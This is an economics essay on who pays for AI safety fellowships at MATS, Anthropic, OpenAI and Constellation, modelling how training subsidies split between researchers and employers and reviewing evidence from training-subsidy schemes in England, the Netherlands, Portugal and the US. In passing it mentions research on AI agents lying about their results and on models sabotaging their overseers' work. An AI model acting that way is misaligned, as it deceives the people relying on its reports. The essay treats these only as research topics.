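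Salaries probably understate what the mentors add, because an extra $62,000 will fund another fellow but won't produce another good mentor. If a shortage of mentors limits the size of MATS, the labs' staff are supplying the scarcer part of the training. In the long run, donors can help supply mentors by funding fellows who later become mentors themselves. Sara Price, for example, went through MATS before she joined Anthropic, and is now on the company's list of possible mentors for its own fellows.

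Mentors and their employers also benefit. The projects on MATS's *Google DeepMind* page include finding out why AI agents lie about their results and building test environments for research on sabotage by models. These are close to the mentors' own research, so DeepMind's staff get junior collaborators, and its hiring managers get informed opinions about those collaborators. At Anthropic's rates, DeepMind would spend about $88,000 on a fellow's stipend and compute for 12 weeks, but through MATS it pays at most for the mentor's time.

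Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* is even harder to tell apart from a lab programme. It has mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a research budget of about $15,000 a month per fellow. With the $8,400 monthly stipend that cleverhack lists, five months cost about $117,000 per fellow, close to what Anthropic spends. Constellation, which is partly funded by Coefficient Giving, also handles applications for Anthropic's programme and provides desks in Berkeley for Anthropic and OpenAI fellows. So Anthropic and philanthropists pay similar amounts for similar fellowships through the same nonprofit. If the labs pay Constellation less than its services cost, donors are also subsidising the labs' own programmes.

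### Why the labs pay

A lab might pay for a fellowship to identify good researchers, attract people, get research done cheaply or help the field. The evidence fits some of these motives better than others.

Anthropic openly uses its fellowship programme to judge potential employees. It told applicants in 2025 that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". At the time, fellowships lasted two months, after which Anthropic decided whether to extend them by four. This suited a trial, because the company could stop paying weaker fellows early. It has since moved to four months for everyone, which costs more and adds less to what it knows about the weakest fellows. It also encourages fellows to publish, which helps rival labs to judge them. Screening is therefore probably one reason for the programme, but it does not explain the present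 form well.

Recruitment explains the fellowships better. Anthropic asks for applicants who are interested in working there full-time, and more than a third of past fellows have taken full-time jobs at the company. Anthropic nearly doubled the stipend within a few months, and OpenAI then matched it, as competing recruiters would. A company that only wanted to test people, and already had over 2,000 applicants, would have little need to pay more unless the best applicants had other offers.

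There is also a good case that fellowships provide cheap research, at least for Anthropic. A fellow's stipend is 57% of what a junior employee on $350,000 would earn over the same period, and the fellow works on a problem that Anthropic's researchers proposed. One fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the safeguards on some of its more capable models. But fellows can't use most of Anthropic's internal systems, and competitors can read the papers. A company interested only in cheap labour would have fellows work on its own code, as OpenAI does with its residents.

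Public spirit could explain why Anthropic accepts those restrictions and helps fellows find safety jobs at other organisations. Anthropic has shown that it will pay to train other organisations' staff. UK Fundraising's *Anthropic launches $150mn Claude Corps fellowship to place AI-trained workers* (2026) describes a $150 million scheme that will place 1,000 people in American nonprofits for a year. According to Anthropic's *Claude Corps*, each participant receives a salary of $85,000 and five hours of training a week. The budget is about as large as the total that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. The scheme may also benefit Anthropic commercially, since at least 400 nonprofits will learn to rely on Claude.

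OpenAI's motives are harder to judge because its Safety Fellowship has only just begun. Its announcement referred to developing "the next generation of talent" but did not mention jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Concern for its reputation is a plausible motive, but the timing is weak evidence for it because OpenAI must have spent more than a few hours arranging mentors, money and office space.

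The recruits and research Anthropic gets could justify most of the expense, even if it had no generous motive. Even $214,000 seems a reasonable price for a recruit its staff have already worked with for four months. A purely generous lab would also fund training that brings it neither employees nor research, and the labs do little of that in AI safety.

### What the labs leave to others

Lab programmes still train only a small share of AI safety fellows. Kairos and Constellation expected at least 2,000 fellows in 2026 alone, about ten times as many as Anthropic has taken in nearly two years, although the labs' share of full-time, paid places must be larger.

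The labs pay for very little of people's early exploration of what AI safety is and whether they might be good at it. Anthropic accepts people with no machine learning experience, but Rumage notes that applicants who have done relevant work have a better chance. DeepMind funds some early training through the Research Ready scheme, in which the University of Cambridge offers paid eight-week placements to undergraduates and recent graduates from under-represented backgrounds, though their projects can be on any aspect of AI.

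A lab has little reason to pay for an introductory safety course. Most BlueDot students do not end up in full-time safety jobs, and many of the rest work outside the labs, so a company that sponsored the course would be paying mostly for people it will never hire. It can instead wait until ARENA, MATS and other programs have narrowed the pool of candidates, then offer a good fellowship to the few who remain.

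The labs give even less support to policy careers. Nonprofits run the fellowships described in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The Federation's fellows work on questions such as how government should evaluate frontier models before using them. Anthropic's economics and policy track is the closest equivalent at a lab. It pays for research under Anthropic's mentors, which is useful experience but different from training for work in a ministry or a legislature.

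More lab money for training government officials may not be welcome, because companies have an interest in how their regulators think. An official whose training Anthropic funded might find it awkward to rule on the company's next model. Donors have interests too, but foundations don't need a government's permission to release a product.

The same difficulty arises with independent evaluators such as METR and the government institutes, which test the labs' models. No lab has a programme designed to staff them. Anthropic has helped many of its fellows find safety work elsewhere, so some may join evaluators, but a lab would rather keep the best for itself. Donor-funded programmes have sent people to evaluators more deliberately. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at employers including METR and the British and American institutes as well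 as the labs. MATS has also begun a salaried residency for researchers with independent agendas. According to cleverhack, it takes up to 30 people a year for six months to two years, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

Foreign applicants also depend more on donors. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. OpenAI accepts people on certain student and exchange visas and considers others case by case. MATS sponsors exchange visas where necessary, and Astra helps its international fellows with theirs. A researcher with no right to work in any of those three countries may be able to train in Berkeley or London only through a donor-funded fellowship.

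## The public value of safety work and who captures a training subsidy

So far, the gap argument has depended on trainees lacking money or leaving the employer that trained them. A stronger version, which requires neither, is that safety research may benefit people who don't employ the researcher or buy anything from the employer. If it does, too few people will train for it even in Becker's competitive market.

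Suppose training again costs $60,000 but adds only $15,000 a year to what a researcher's work is worth to an employer. Over three years the researcher would earn back only $45,000, so nobody pays for the training, even if borrowing is easy and staff are loyal. If the better research also has a public value of $10,000 a year, the total return is $75,000 and the training should have gone ahead. Wages don't reflect that extra $10,000 because no employer receives it.

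Labs have private reasons to employ safety researchers. Customers avoid models that leak their data, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers. One recruit, Jan Leike, had criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safety project would lower the chance of it by one in 10,000. The project is worth $1 billion to the world. If the company's owners would bear $1 trillion of the damage, the project is worth only $100 million to them, so they wouldn't pay $200 million for it.

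Research in general seems to have a lot of public value. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) cites a survey by Zvi Griliches in which most estimates of the return to society from research and development fall between 20% and 60%. It also cites a calculation by Chad Jones and John Williams that the best amount of research could be four times the actual amount.

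An estimate for AI safety would be much harder to make, because the main benefit would be a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Some safety research may even do net harm by making powerful systems easier to sell and so speeding up their development. A donor who funds training for its public value therefore has to judge the particular research as well as the field.

Trainees who care about the public can close part of the gap themselves. In the example, a researcher who would give up $5,000 a year to do useful work would break even on the training. Some of the 30% of MATS alumni who said they would have come without a stipend were presumably willing to make this kind of sacrifice. But few people can afford to pay for everything that others gain from their work.

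### Three gaps and their remedies

| Gap | Who benefits without paying | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Nobody: the trainee would pay, but lacks the cash | A loan |
| Poaching | Later employers | A subsidy as large as their gain, ideally at their expense |
| Public value | People outside the labour market | Payment for safety work, or a law that requires it |

A remedy for one gap can be useless or wasteful for another. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that if only some trainees are short of money, a subsidy will lead the others to train more than is worthwhile. They add that better loans do not address the benefits that training brings to future employers.

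If nobody can check how much a firm teaches, the firm will teach the same amount with a subsidy as without one, and keep the money. A donor runs less risk of this by paying a separate school such as ARENA than by paying a lab.

The three gaps also justify different amounts. To close the finance gap, a donor might lend a technical fellow $62,000 and get much of it back. Poaching would justify a grant of about $24,000 in the earlier example with five competing employers. Public value comes to $30,000 over three years in the example above, but a donor who thinks a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to the public could justify almost any stipend. The case for paying the whole cost of a fellowship therefore depends mainly on public value.

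### Paying for training or paying for safety work

If safety work pays less than it is worth, training people for it is an indirect solution. Suppose a graduate of a donor-funded programme can earn $350,000 on a lab's product team or $250,000 at a safety nonprofit. The donor has already spent the grant, and the nonprofit still pays $100,000 less. Most of ARENA's syllabus would be useful in either job.

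The objection is weaker for specialised topics. Knowing how to test whether a model would sabotage its overseers' work is more useful in a safety job than on a product team. A fellowship also pays for some safety research while it lasts. Programmes choose people who want to work on safety, which may be why so few MATS alumni, by Kidd's estimate, work on making AI more capable at frontier labs. But people who would do safety work for modest pay are the most likely to train for it without a grant.

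A donor could tie the money to safety work by lending fellows the cost of the fellowship and cancelling a fifth of the debt for each year they spend in a safety job. On a loan of $62,000, the cancelled debt would be worth $12,400 a year, about 5% of a $250,000 salary. The donor would then have to decide which jobs at a lab count as safety work.

### How employers and researchers divide a subsidy

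Even if every graduate works in safety, their employers may capture part of the grant's benefit. Economists call the division of a tax's burden or a subsidy's benefit its incidence. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, distinguish who must legally pay a tax from who ends up poorer because of it. American law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but on the standard view employees bear all of it. The same principles apply to spending programmes, so the fellow who receives a stipend may not be the one who ends up better off.

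*Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?* (Rothstein 2009) gives the textbook model for a tax on workers. A subsidy works the same way with the sign reversed. How it is split between workers and employers depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, *S*, is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to do safety research when the reward for it rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, *D*, is the percentage by which employers cut the number of posts when pay rises by 1%.

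Suppose a donor gives each researcher a subsidy equal to a share *s* of the wage, and let *x* be the proportional change in the wage after the market adjusts.

1. Researchers get the wage plus the subsidy, so their reward changes by *x* + *s* and their number by *S*(*x* + *s*).
2. Employers pay only the wage, so the number of posts changes by −*Dx*.
3. Each working researcher fills one post, so the two changes are equal: *S*(*x* + *s*) = −*Dx*.
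4. Solving for the change in the wage gives *x* = −*sS*/(*S* + *D*).

Pay falls because the subsidy draws more people into the field. Employers capture a share *S*/(*S* + *D*) of the subsidy through lower pay, and researchers keep the rest. Substituting *x* into the second step shows that employment rises by *sSD*/(*S* + *D*).

A $62,000 fellowship equals 10% of the pay of someone who earns $155,000 a year for four years. The table shows the effect of a 10% subsidy when *S* is 1. The last column assumes a salary of $200,000.

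| *D* | Change in pay | Employers' share of the subsidy | Rise in employment | Donor's cost per extra researcher per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | all | none | no extra researchers |
| 0.5 | −6.7% | two thirds | 3.3% | $600,000 |
| 2 | −3.3% | one third | 6.7% | $300,000 |

Subsidising 1,000 researchers by $20,000 each costs $20 million a year. If *D* is 0.5, the subsidy adds 33 researchers, so each additional researcher costs the donor about $600,000, three times a researcher's salary. The cost is so high because the donor also subsidises everyone who would have done the work anyway.

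The donor could instead pay the full salaries of new posts at a nonprofit. This would raise pay slightly and lead other employers to cut some posts, so ten new posts would add about 6.7 researchers overall if *D* is 0.5, and 3.3 if *D* is 2. Each extra researcher would cost $300,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second, the reverse of the figures for training. In this model, subsidising training adds researchers more cheaply only if *D* is greater than 1.

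The model assumes a small subsidy and a single competitive market in which researchers are equally good and earn the same, and in which pay can fall. It also assumes that every researcher gets the subsidy, but only while working in safety. It treats training as a payment that attracts people. If training also makes them better at the work, employers may want more of them, and pay may not fall at all.

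### Evidence from other subsidies

Rothstein dropped some of these assumptions and applied the model to the earned income tax credit, a US subsidy for low earners. In his preferred simulation, employers capture 36 cents of each dollar through lower pay. Women with children gain 83 cents. Women without children, who cannot get the credit in his simulation, lose 18 cents because competition for the same jobs lowers their pay too. These figures depend on the elasticities he assumed. *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?* (2010) instead compares US states that supplement the credit by different amounts. A 10% more generous credit was associated with 5% lower hourly pay for high-school dropouts, a large drop, since 10% more credit is worth much less than 10% of pay. College graduates' pay did not change.

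Self-taught AI safety researchers are in the same position as the women without children. If half of all safety researchers get a 10% subsidy and *D* is 0.5, everyone's pay falls by 3.3%. The subsidised half still have a net gain of 6.7%, while the others lose 3.3%.

Markets for scientists are a closer comparison than low-paid work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that the supply of scientists responds so little to pay that much of US government research spending goes into higher salaries. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy, raised physicists' pay by 6.2%.

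If safety researchers were as scarce as physicists, *S* would be well below 1. With *S* at 0.2 and *D* at 0.5, employers would capture only 29% of a 10% subsidy, but employment would rise by just 1.4%. Safety researchers are probably easier to find, though, since a fellowship takes months instead of years and MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

Romer concluded that governments should train more scientists, since money for research achieves little if the number of researchers is fixed. By the same reasoning, money for training just lowers pay if the number of posts is fixed. The blog post *Leave science careers to the market?* describes a similar complaint by Colin Macilwain, who argued in *Nature* that employers support schemes encouraging American children to become scientists because a larger supply of scientists saves them money. Romer had partly allowed for this danger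 by suggesting that government balance its spending on the supply of scientists against its spending on demand for them.

### What limits hiring at the labs

For a frontier lab, *D* may be low because salaries are a small part of its spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. A hundred more safety researchers at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, less than 0.1% of that. If Anthropic wanted them, a 10% difference in their pay would hardly affect whether it hired them.

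The cost of compute lowers *D* further. If a researcher paid $350,000 a year also uses $15,000 of compute a month, the amount Anthropic gives its fellows, the total cost is $530,000 a year, and a 10% fall in pay reduces it by 6.6%. Employees who experiment on the largest models probably use far more. At $700,000 of compute a year, a 10% fall in pay would reduce the total by only 3.3%. A lab may also run short of chips, in which case safety experiments compete with training new models and serving customers.

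New researchers need supervisors too. If a lab has 20 senior safety researchers and each can guide three juniors, it can take on at most 60 juniors, whatever salary it offers.

The priorities of a lab's leaders can affect its safety work more than the cost of recruits does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of very advanced AI. He was a critic of the company, which did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, cheaper recruits would have done little to increase OpenAI's work on safety.

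Regulation could create posts that labs would not choose to fund. The United States has no comprehensive AI safety law, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* notes, so labs mostly decide for themselves how much testing to do. A law that required more testing would raise demand for evaluators even without training grants. It would also make that demand less sensitive to pay, because labs would have to fill the posts at whatever salary it took. Training grants might then mostly reduce the labs' cost of obeying the law.

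There is little good evidence on how many safety staff the labs employ. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the labs' investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside what they spent on making systems more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI. The count is rough and has no clear definition of safety work.

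Even twice that number would be small compared with the 2,000 or more fellows Kairos and Constellation expected programmes to train in 2026. Kidd estimated that 24% of MATS alumni worked at companies. The same share of 2,000 fellows would be 480 people in one year, more than all the safety staff Olson counted. The real figure is surely lower, since many fellows are students or join more than one programme, and MATS is unusually selective. Still, the labs would have to expand their safety teams very quickly to employ more than a fraction of the people now in training.

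Job adverts don't suggest that they are doing so. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March, while sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it had around 700 openings, with about 50 in research and fewer in safety. However, one advert can lead to ten hires or none. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which appears to be from 2025, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI than before, more at Google DeepMind, and a lack of entry-level posts on the organisation's job board.

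But some labs seem short of the people they want. OpenAI advertised a post for a researcher on biological and chemical risks with a base salary of up to $445,000, according to The Next Web, and Kidd described a similar shortage at Anthropic. A lab with vacancies and a fixed salary scale doesn't fit the textbook model. Suppose it wants 120 researchers at its usual salary and can find only 100. If ten more suitable graduates became available, the lab would hire all ten at the same salary. It would also gain, because it values each of them at more than that salary. So a grant can benefit a lab a great deal and still do what the donor intended.

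This is more likely for experienced researchers than for people fresh from a fellowship. AI tools may also change what labs want from juniors. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If a lab can choose between a junior researcher and more agents, its hiring will depend more on what the junior costs. This would raise *D*, but the lab might also want fewer juniors at any salary.

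Overall, *D* is probably below 1 for junior safety staff at the labs, except where a lab has posts it cannot fill.

### Nonprofits and government institutes

A nonprofit with a fixed salary budget can hire about 1% more people when pay falls by 1%, so its *D* is 1. If *S* is also 1, a 10% subsidy lowers pay by 5% and raises employment by 5%. The nonprofit captures half the subsidy, as a lab might, but it has no shareholders and spends the saving on more researchers.

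The donor often sets the size of that budget. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds both training programmes and organisations that employ their graduates. A donor who pays to train 100 evaluators without paying for more evaluation jobs may mainly increase the number of applicants for each post.

Few such posts seem to exist. *Coverage roster*, part of one person's undated survey of openings, lists 69 at eight safety organisations, including 12 at Apollo Research, 6 at the British institute and 3 at METR. With 2,000 fellows expected in 2026, that is one opening for every 29 fellows. The list excludes the labs and many nonprofits, and new posts open throughout the year, so there must be fewer fellows per opening than this.

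Many openings also require more experience than new graduates have. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, from the same project, only 11 of the 69 adverts state a minimum level of experience, but the median minimum in those 11 is four years. Anthropic's openings include a nearly identical share of early-career posts.

Government institutes usually have a pay scale and a limited number of posts. Suppose an institute has 100 posts but can fill only 80 at the official salary. If *S* is 1, a 10% subsidy raises the number of willing recruits to 88. The official salary doesn't fall, so the recruits keep the whole subsidy and the institute gets eight more people. If all 100 posts are already full, the same subsidy adds nobody, though the institute can choose from better applicants.

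However, training officials does not raise their institute's pay after the fellowship. If the institute pays $110,000 and a lab pays $350,000, a good fellowship may help an official leave for the lab.

### How the trainee's destination changes the case

| Destination | Public value of the work | Who gains most from the grant | Case for a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab product team | Little, perhaps negative | Trainee and lab | Very weak |
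| Lab safety team with few vacancies | Possibly large | Lab | Weak |
| Lab safety team with unfilled posts | Possibly large | Lab and trainee | Better, if the lab would not pay |
| Nonprofit with a fixed budget | Possibly large | Trainee and nonprofit | Good, if donors also fund posts |
| Government institute with unfilled posts | Possibly large | Trainee | Strong |
| Government institute with no vacancies | Possibly large | Institute, through better applicants | Weak |

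A lab's safety research may be worth as much to the public as a nonprofit's, or more, because the lab can apply it directly to the most widely used models. But the case for a grant is weaker at a lab, because the lab can afford the training and is likely to keep more of the subsidy. People who start their own organisations don't fit the table because they create posts instead of filling them, though a donor may have to fund those posts too.

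Donors have to choose fellows before they know where the fellows will work. They could favour applicants who plan to join an institute, but plans change, and a first job at a lab can lead to a later one in government. They could instead charge a lab a $62,000 fee for each graduate it hires, which would roughly cancel the subsidy for graduates who join labs and leave it in place for everyone else. The lab would pass some of the fee on to recruits through lower pay, just as it captures some of the grant. It could also avoid the fee by waiting a year to hire graduates, unless the agreement covered later hires.

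### Donors whose wealth comes from lab shares

Some people in the field expect Anthropic's staff to become major donors to AI safety as they sell their shares. If those employees pay for fellowships and Anthropic hires the fellows, the industry could seem to be funding its own training after all.

But employees own the shares a lab has given them, and could sell them to buy a house or malaria nets. If an employee pays for a fellowship instead, the lab's other shareholders lose nothing and may gain. Suppose an employee who owns 0.1% of a lab gives $1 million to training. If employers capture two thirds of the gift and this lab hires half the graduates, it saves about $333,000. The donor's portion of that saving is about $333, and the other shareholders get the rest.

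Even if the lab's staff together owned 20% of the company and gave $10 million, they would recover only about $667,000 through their shares, or 7% of the gift. Donations would be equivalent to the lab paying for its own training only if all the shareholders gave in proportion to their holdings. Matching employees' gifts would bring the company closer to this, because the matching money would come from all the shareholders.

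Gifts from staff at several labs could also narrow the funding gap that poaching creates. The money would support training for people whom any lab could hire, somewhat like the apprenticeships that Becker said firms sometimes pay for jointly. But each lab's staff wouldn't necessarily give in proportion to the number of graduates their employer hired. If the donors would otherwise have funded another safety project, the field loses as much when their grant replaces lab spending as it would if the grant came from anyone else.

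This money is less suitable for training evaluators and officials, whose decisions affect the donors' wealth. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares has a financial interest in what the British institute says about Anthropic's next model. Selling the shares first, or giving through a fund that makes its own decisions, would reduce the conflict. Selling early would also protect the programmes from a fall in AI share prices, which could reduce donations just as the labs were cutting hiring.

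## How much subsidised training would have happened anyway in other industries

In the supply-and-demand model above, a training grant costs a lot per extra researcher because most of the money goes to people who would have done the work without it. Governments run the same risk when they pay firms to train staff. Economists' estimates of the share of that training firms would have provided anyway range from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

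### Splitting the effect of a subsidy

Suppose a government pays for 100 people to take a course, at $1,000 each.

1. Sixty of them would have taken the course without the scheme. Evaluators call this part of the spending deadweight.
2. The other 40 are additional, meaning that they would not have trained without the money.
3. The course has a limited number of places, so ten people outside the scheme who wanted to take it can't. The number of trained people rises by 30.
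4. Six of those 30 take posts that other suitable people would have filled, which is displacement. The occupation gains 24 workers.

The government has paid $1,000 per trainee but nearly $4,200 per extra worker. Some of the 40 might have paid for the course themselves a year later, but an evaluator who stopped after one year would still count them as additional.

Nobody can observe what the trainees would otherwise have done, so evaluators look for a comparison group. The usual calculation is a difference in differences:

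effect = (*P₂* − *P₁*) − (*C₂* − *C₁*)

*P* is the rate of training where the scheme runs, *C* is the rate in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 mean before and after. If the share of firms that train rises from 8% to 11% where the scheme runs and from 8% to 10% elsewhere, the effect is one percentage point. This method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme, and if the scheme does not affect the comparison group.

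### Free courses for low-skilled workers in England

From 2002 to 2006, the British government ran Employer Training Pilots in parts of England for employees who lacked the basic qualifications expected of a school-leaver at 16. Employers got free or subsidised courses, worth about £1,000 per person for the main qualification. In most areas the government also compensated employers for wages paid during 35 or 70 hours of study.

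Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2006), in *Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers*, surveyed employers in eight pilot areas and two similar areas without the scheme. They estimated that about 8% of eligible employers would have provided this kind of training anyway. The pilots raised that share by 0.4 points in the first areas to join and by 0.7 points in the next, and neither rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. By their rough calculation, only 10% to 15% of the training under the scheme was additional. (A rise from 8% to 8.5% would imply about 6% if every employer that trained had used the scheme, but presumably some trained without it.)

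The scheme was open to every eligible employer and widely advertised, and employers that already planned to train had the most obvious reason to sign up. Since 92% of employers weren't providing such training, the subsidy could have persuaded many to start, but most of those with no plans to train didn't sign up, even though the government was offering to pay for the course. A donor therefore can't infer from a low general rate of training that its own grantees would have gone untrained.

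The estimates are imprecise. For the second group of areas, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3 points, and a 3-point rise would have been a respectable result. For the first group, the upper limit is a rise of 1.4 points. The published version of the study, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011), had a longer follow-up and still found no significant effect over the first three years.

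The government had been much more optimistic. HM Treasury's press release *Employer training pilots* (2003) said that the pilots had trained over 14,000 workers in their first year who would otherwise have gone without. If 10% to 15% of the training was additional, the number of such workers was about 1,400 to 2,100.

Abramovsky and colleagues also suggest that some of the new training may have replaced other courses, if colleges were short of capacity and switched to the subsidised ones. A fellowship that depends on a small pool of mentors could displace other training in the same way.

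### A Dutch tax break that employers waited for

In 1998 the Netherlands let employers deduct an extra 40% of the cost of training workers aged 40 or over from their taxable profits. Profits were taxed at 35%, so this saved employers 14 cents for every guilder they spent training them.

*Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2000) reports that, in a survey of workers at the end of 1999, 55% of 41-year-olds had taken some training in the past year, against 38% of 39-year-olds. There was no such jump in 1994. An evaluator using only these figures would have credited the tax break with a rise of 17 percentage points.

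But 39-year-olds are a poor comparison group if employers respond to the tax break by training fewer of them. Leuven and Oosterbeek therefore estimated what the training rate at each age would have been without the change in the law. They assumed that it would have risen by 18.5 percentage points since 1994, as it had for workers aged 25 to 30, who were too young for the tax break to matter.

| Age | Trained in 1994 | Expected in 1999 without the tax break | Actual in 1999 | Difference |
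|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 42% | 61% | 38% | −23 points |
| 41 | 39% | 58% | 55% | −3 points |

On these figures, the gap opened because employers trained fewer 39-year-olds, not because they trained more 41-year-olds. Some may have sent an older colleague instead, and others may have waited until the worker turned 40. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004), the published version under the same title, attribute most of the gap to waiting. In that case, the government was giving up tax revenue to get the same training a year or two later.

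The 1999 survey included only 204 people aged 39 or 41. When Leuven and Oosterbeek widened the groups to five years on either side of 40, the fall among the younger workers shrank to 9 points and could have been due to chance. They found no significant rise among the older workers, however wide the groups were.

### Grants that firms had to apply for

The results look better for schemes in which firms apply for a grant. *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?* (Holzer, Block and colleagues, 1993) followed manufacturers in Michigan that had applied to the state for training money. Over three years, firms that received a grant had a large but one-time increase in training hours and a more lasting fall in scrap, the output they had to throw away. The study measured all of a firm's training, so a firm that had only used the grant to pay for its existing courses would have shown no increase.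 The fall in scrap also suggests that work on the factory floor had changed.

The best evidence comes from Portugal. From 2007 to 2011, about 2,000 firms a year applied to a training programme backed by the European Union, and fewer than half won grants. Grants averaged about €30,000 and covered between 30% and 80% of the cost of training, with the highest rates for general training at small firms in poor regions. Martins (2021), in *Employee Training and Firm Performance*, compared the firms that won grants with those that applied and failed. The unsuccessful applicants are a better comparison group than all other firms because they also wanted to train. The winners had stronger applications, but the two groups had followed similar paths for years beforehand.

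Portuguese law already required firms to provide 35 hours of training per employee a year, and firms could use the grants to meet this requirement. This was good reason to expect a lot of deadweight, meaning training that would have happened without the subsidy. But the successful applicants were providing only about ten hours per worker, so they could still add much more.

Martins had data on training hours only for the 2010 round, and only for the year before and the year after the decision. Firms with a grant increased their training by 2,492 hours more than rejected firms did, while the grants paid for an average of 3,359 hours. If all the subsidised hours took place in that first year, about 74% of them were additional. The share was probably higher, because only 46% of the money was available by then, so some of the hours probably came later. If the hours were delivered in proportion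 to the money, the grants had paid for about 1,545 hours by then, and the firms had added about 950 more. Martins could not check this, because his data on hours ended in 2011.

His other data suggest that firms with grants had not merely brought training forward. Their extra spending on training faded by the third or fourth year after they applied. If they had only moved training earlier, a broader measure of their staff costs, which includes training, might then have fallen below its level at rejected firms, but it did not. Firms with grants also employed about 4% more people within a year, relative to rejected firms, and their sales grew faster.

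A much larger American study, *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025), uses records of state training grants to more than 8,000 firms in 18 states. The researchers matched each recipient to a similar firm in the same industry without a grant. After five years, recipients were about 15% larger than expected from their matches. The study has no data on training hours, but the researchers argue that the grants can't have merely replaced private spending, because then the firms wouldn't have changed.

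The effect is large enough to raise some doubt. The average matched recipient had 144 workers, so 15% growth means about 22 more. Over the five years, it received about $150,000 in grants and, under the usual matching rules, spent a similar amount itself. It would be surprising if $300,000 of training caused all of that growth. Firms may apply for training grants because they already plan to expand, and Dillon and colleagues could match firms on past size and hiring but not on their plans.

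### Which schemes added training

By Becker's reasoning, a subsidy should add the most training when the skills are general and neither firms nor workers can afford to pay for them. It might also add more training among workers who would otherwise get little.

| Scheme | Whom it was meant to train | How firms got the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pilots | Staff with few qualifications | Open to every eligible employer | 10–15% additional |
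| Dutch tax break | Workers aged 40 or over | Automatic | Mostly later training, little or none of it extra |
| Michigan grants | Manufacturing workers | By application | Large one-time increase |
| Portuguese grants | Staff at all levels | By application, with a score | About 74% additional, perhaps more |
| Grants in 18 US states | Current and newly hired staff | By application, usually with matching funds | Unmeasured, but firms grew |

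The evidence doesn't fit that expectation well. The English pilots paid for general qualifications for people who had very few, and offered small employers the most generous terms, yet their result is one of the worst in the table. The more successful schemes didn't mainly fund poor firms either. The average Portuguese recipient had 112 workers and annual sales of €19 million, and American recipients were larger and older than other firms and paid higher wages.

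Lack of money may still have mattered in Portugal. Martins suggests that the grants did so well partly because firms found it hard to borrow during the financial crisis and the euro debt crisis that followed. He also thinks it helped that firms had to explain why they needed the training. In the table, the schemes with applications look better than those without. But it isn't clear why an application should screen out deadweight, since firms that already have a training plan can describe one most easily.

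The studies also measured different things. The English employer survey recorded whether a firm provided any training of the right kind, so a firm that trained ten people instead of five would have counted as unchanged. A separate survey of employees would have detected that increase, but it also found only small, insignificant effects. Martins counted hours of training. The five schemes differ in so many ways that we can't say with much confidence which feature made the difference.

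### How far this applies to frontier labs

A frontier lab resembles the English employers that would have trained their staff without a subsidy. Abramovsky and colleagues found that a workplace was more likely to be providing such training already if it was large, belonged to a bigger organisation, or had a business plan or training budget. Anthropic already pays for its own fellows, and Martins's explanation about scarce credit would not apply to it. If a donor offered to cover the fellows' stipends, Anthropic would probably accept and run much the same programme.

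The one argument for subsidising labs is poaching. Dillon and colleagues found that grants were more common in labour markets where many employers compete for the same workers. On average, a local industry had about a 20% chance of receiving at least one grant in a given year, but 3 percentage points less where hiring was substantially more concentrated in a few firms. They take this as a sign that firms in competitive markets hold back from training, and AI labs certainly compete for staff. However, the extra growth after a grant was only slightly larger in the competitive markets (17% against 11%), and the difference could be due to chance.

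The cost to a donor of each additional fellow depends heavily on what share of the training would not have happened without the subsidy. If a technical MATS fellow costs $62,000 in stipend and compute, each additional fellow would cost about $84,000 at the Portuguese rate and between $410,000 and $620,000 at the English rate.

Neither rate should be applied directly to MATS, because these governments paid employers, whereas safety donors mostly pay trainees through nonprofits. An English employer could take the subsidy and cut its own training budget by the same amount, but a MATS fellow has no such budget and, without the funding, would have had to live on savings, join another programme or keep their old job.

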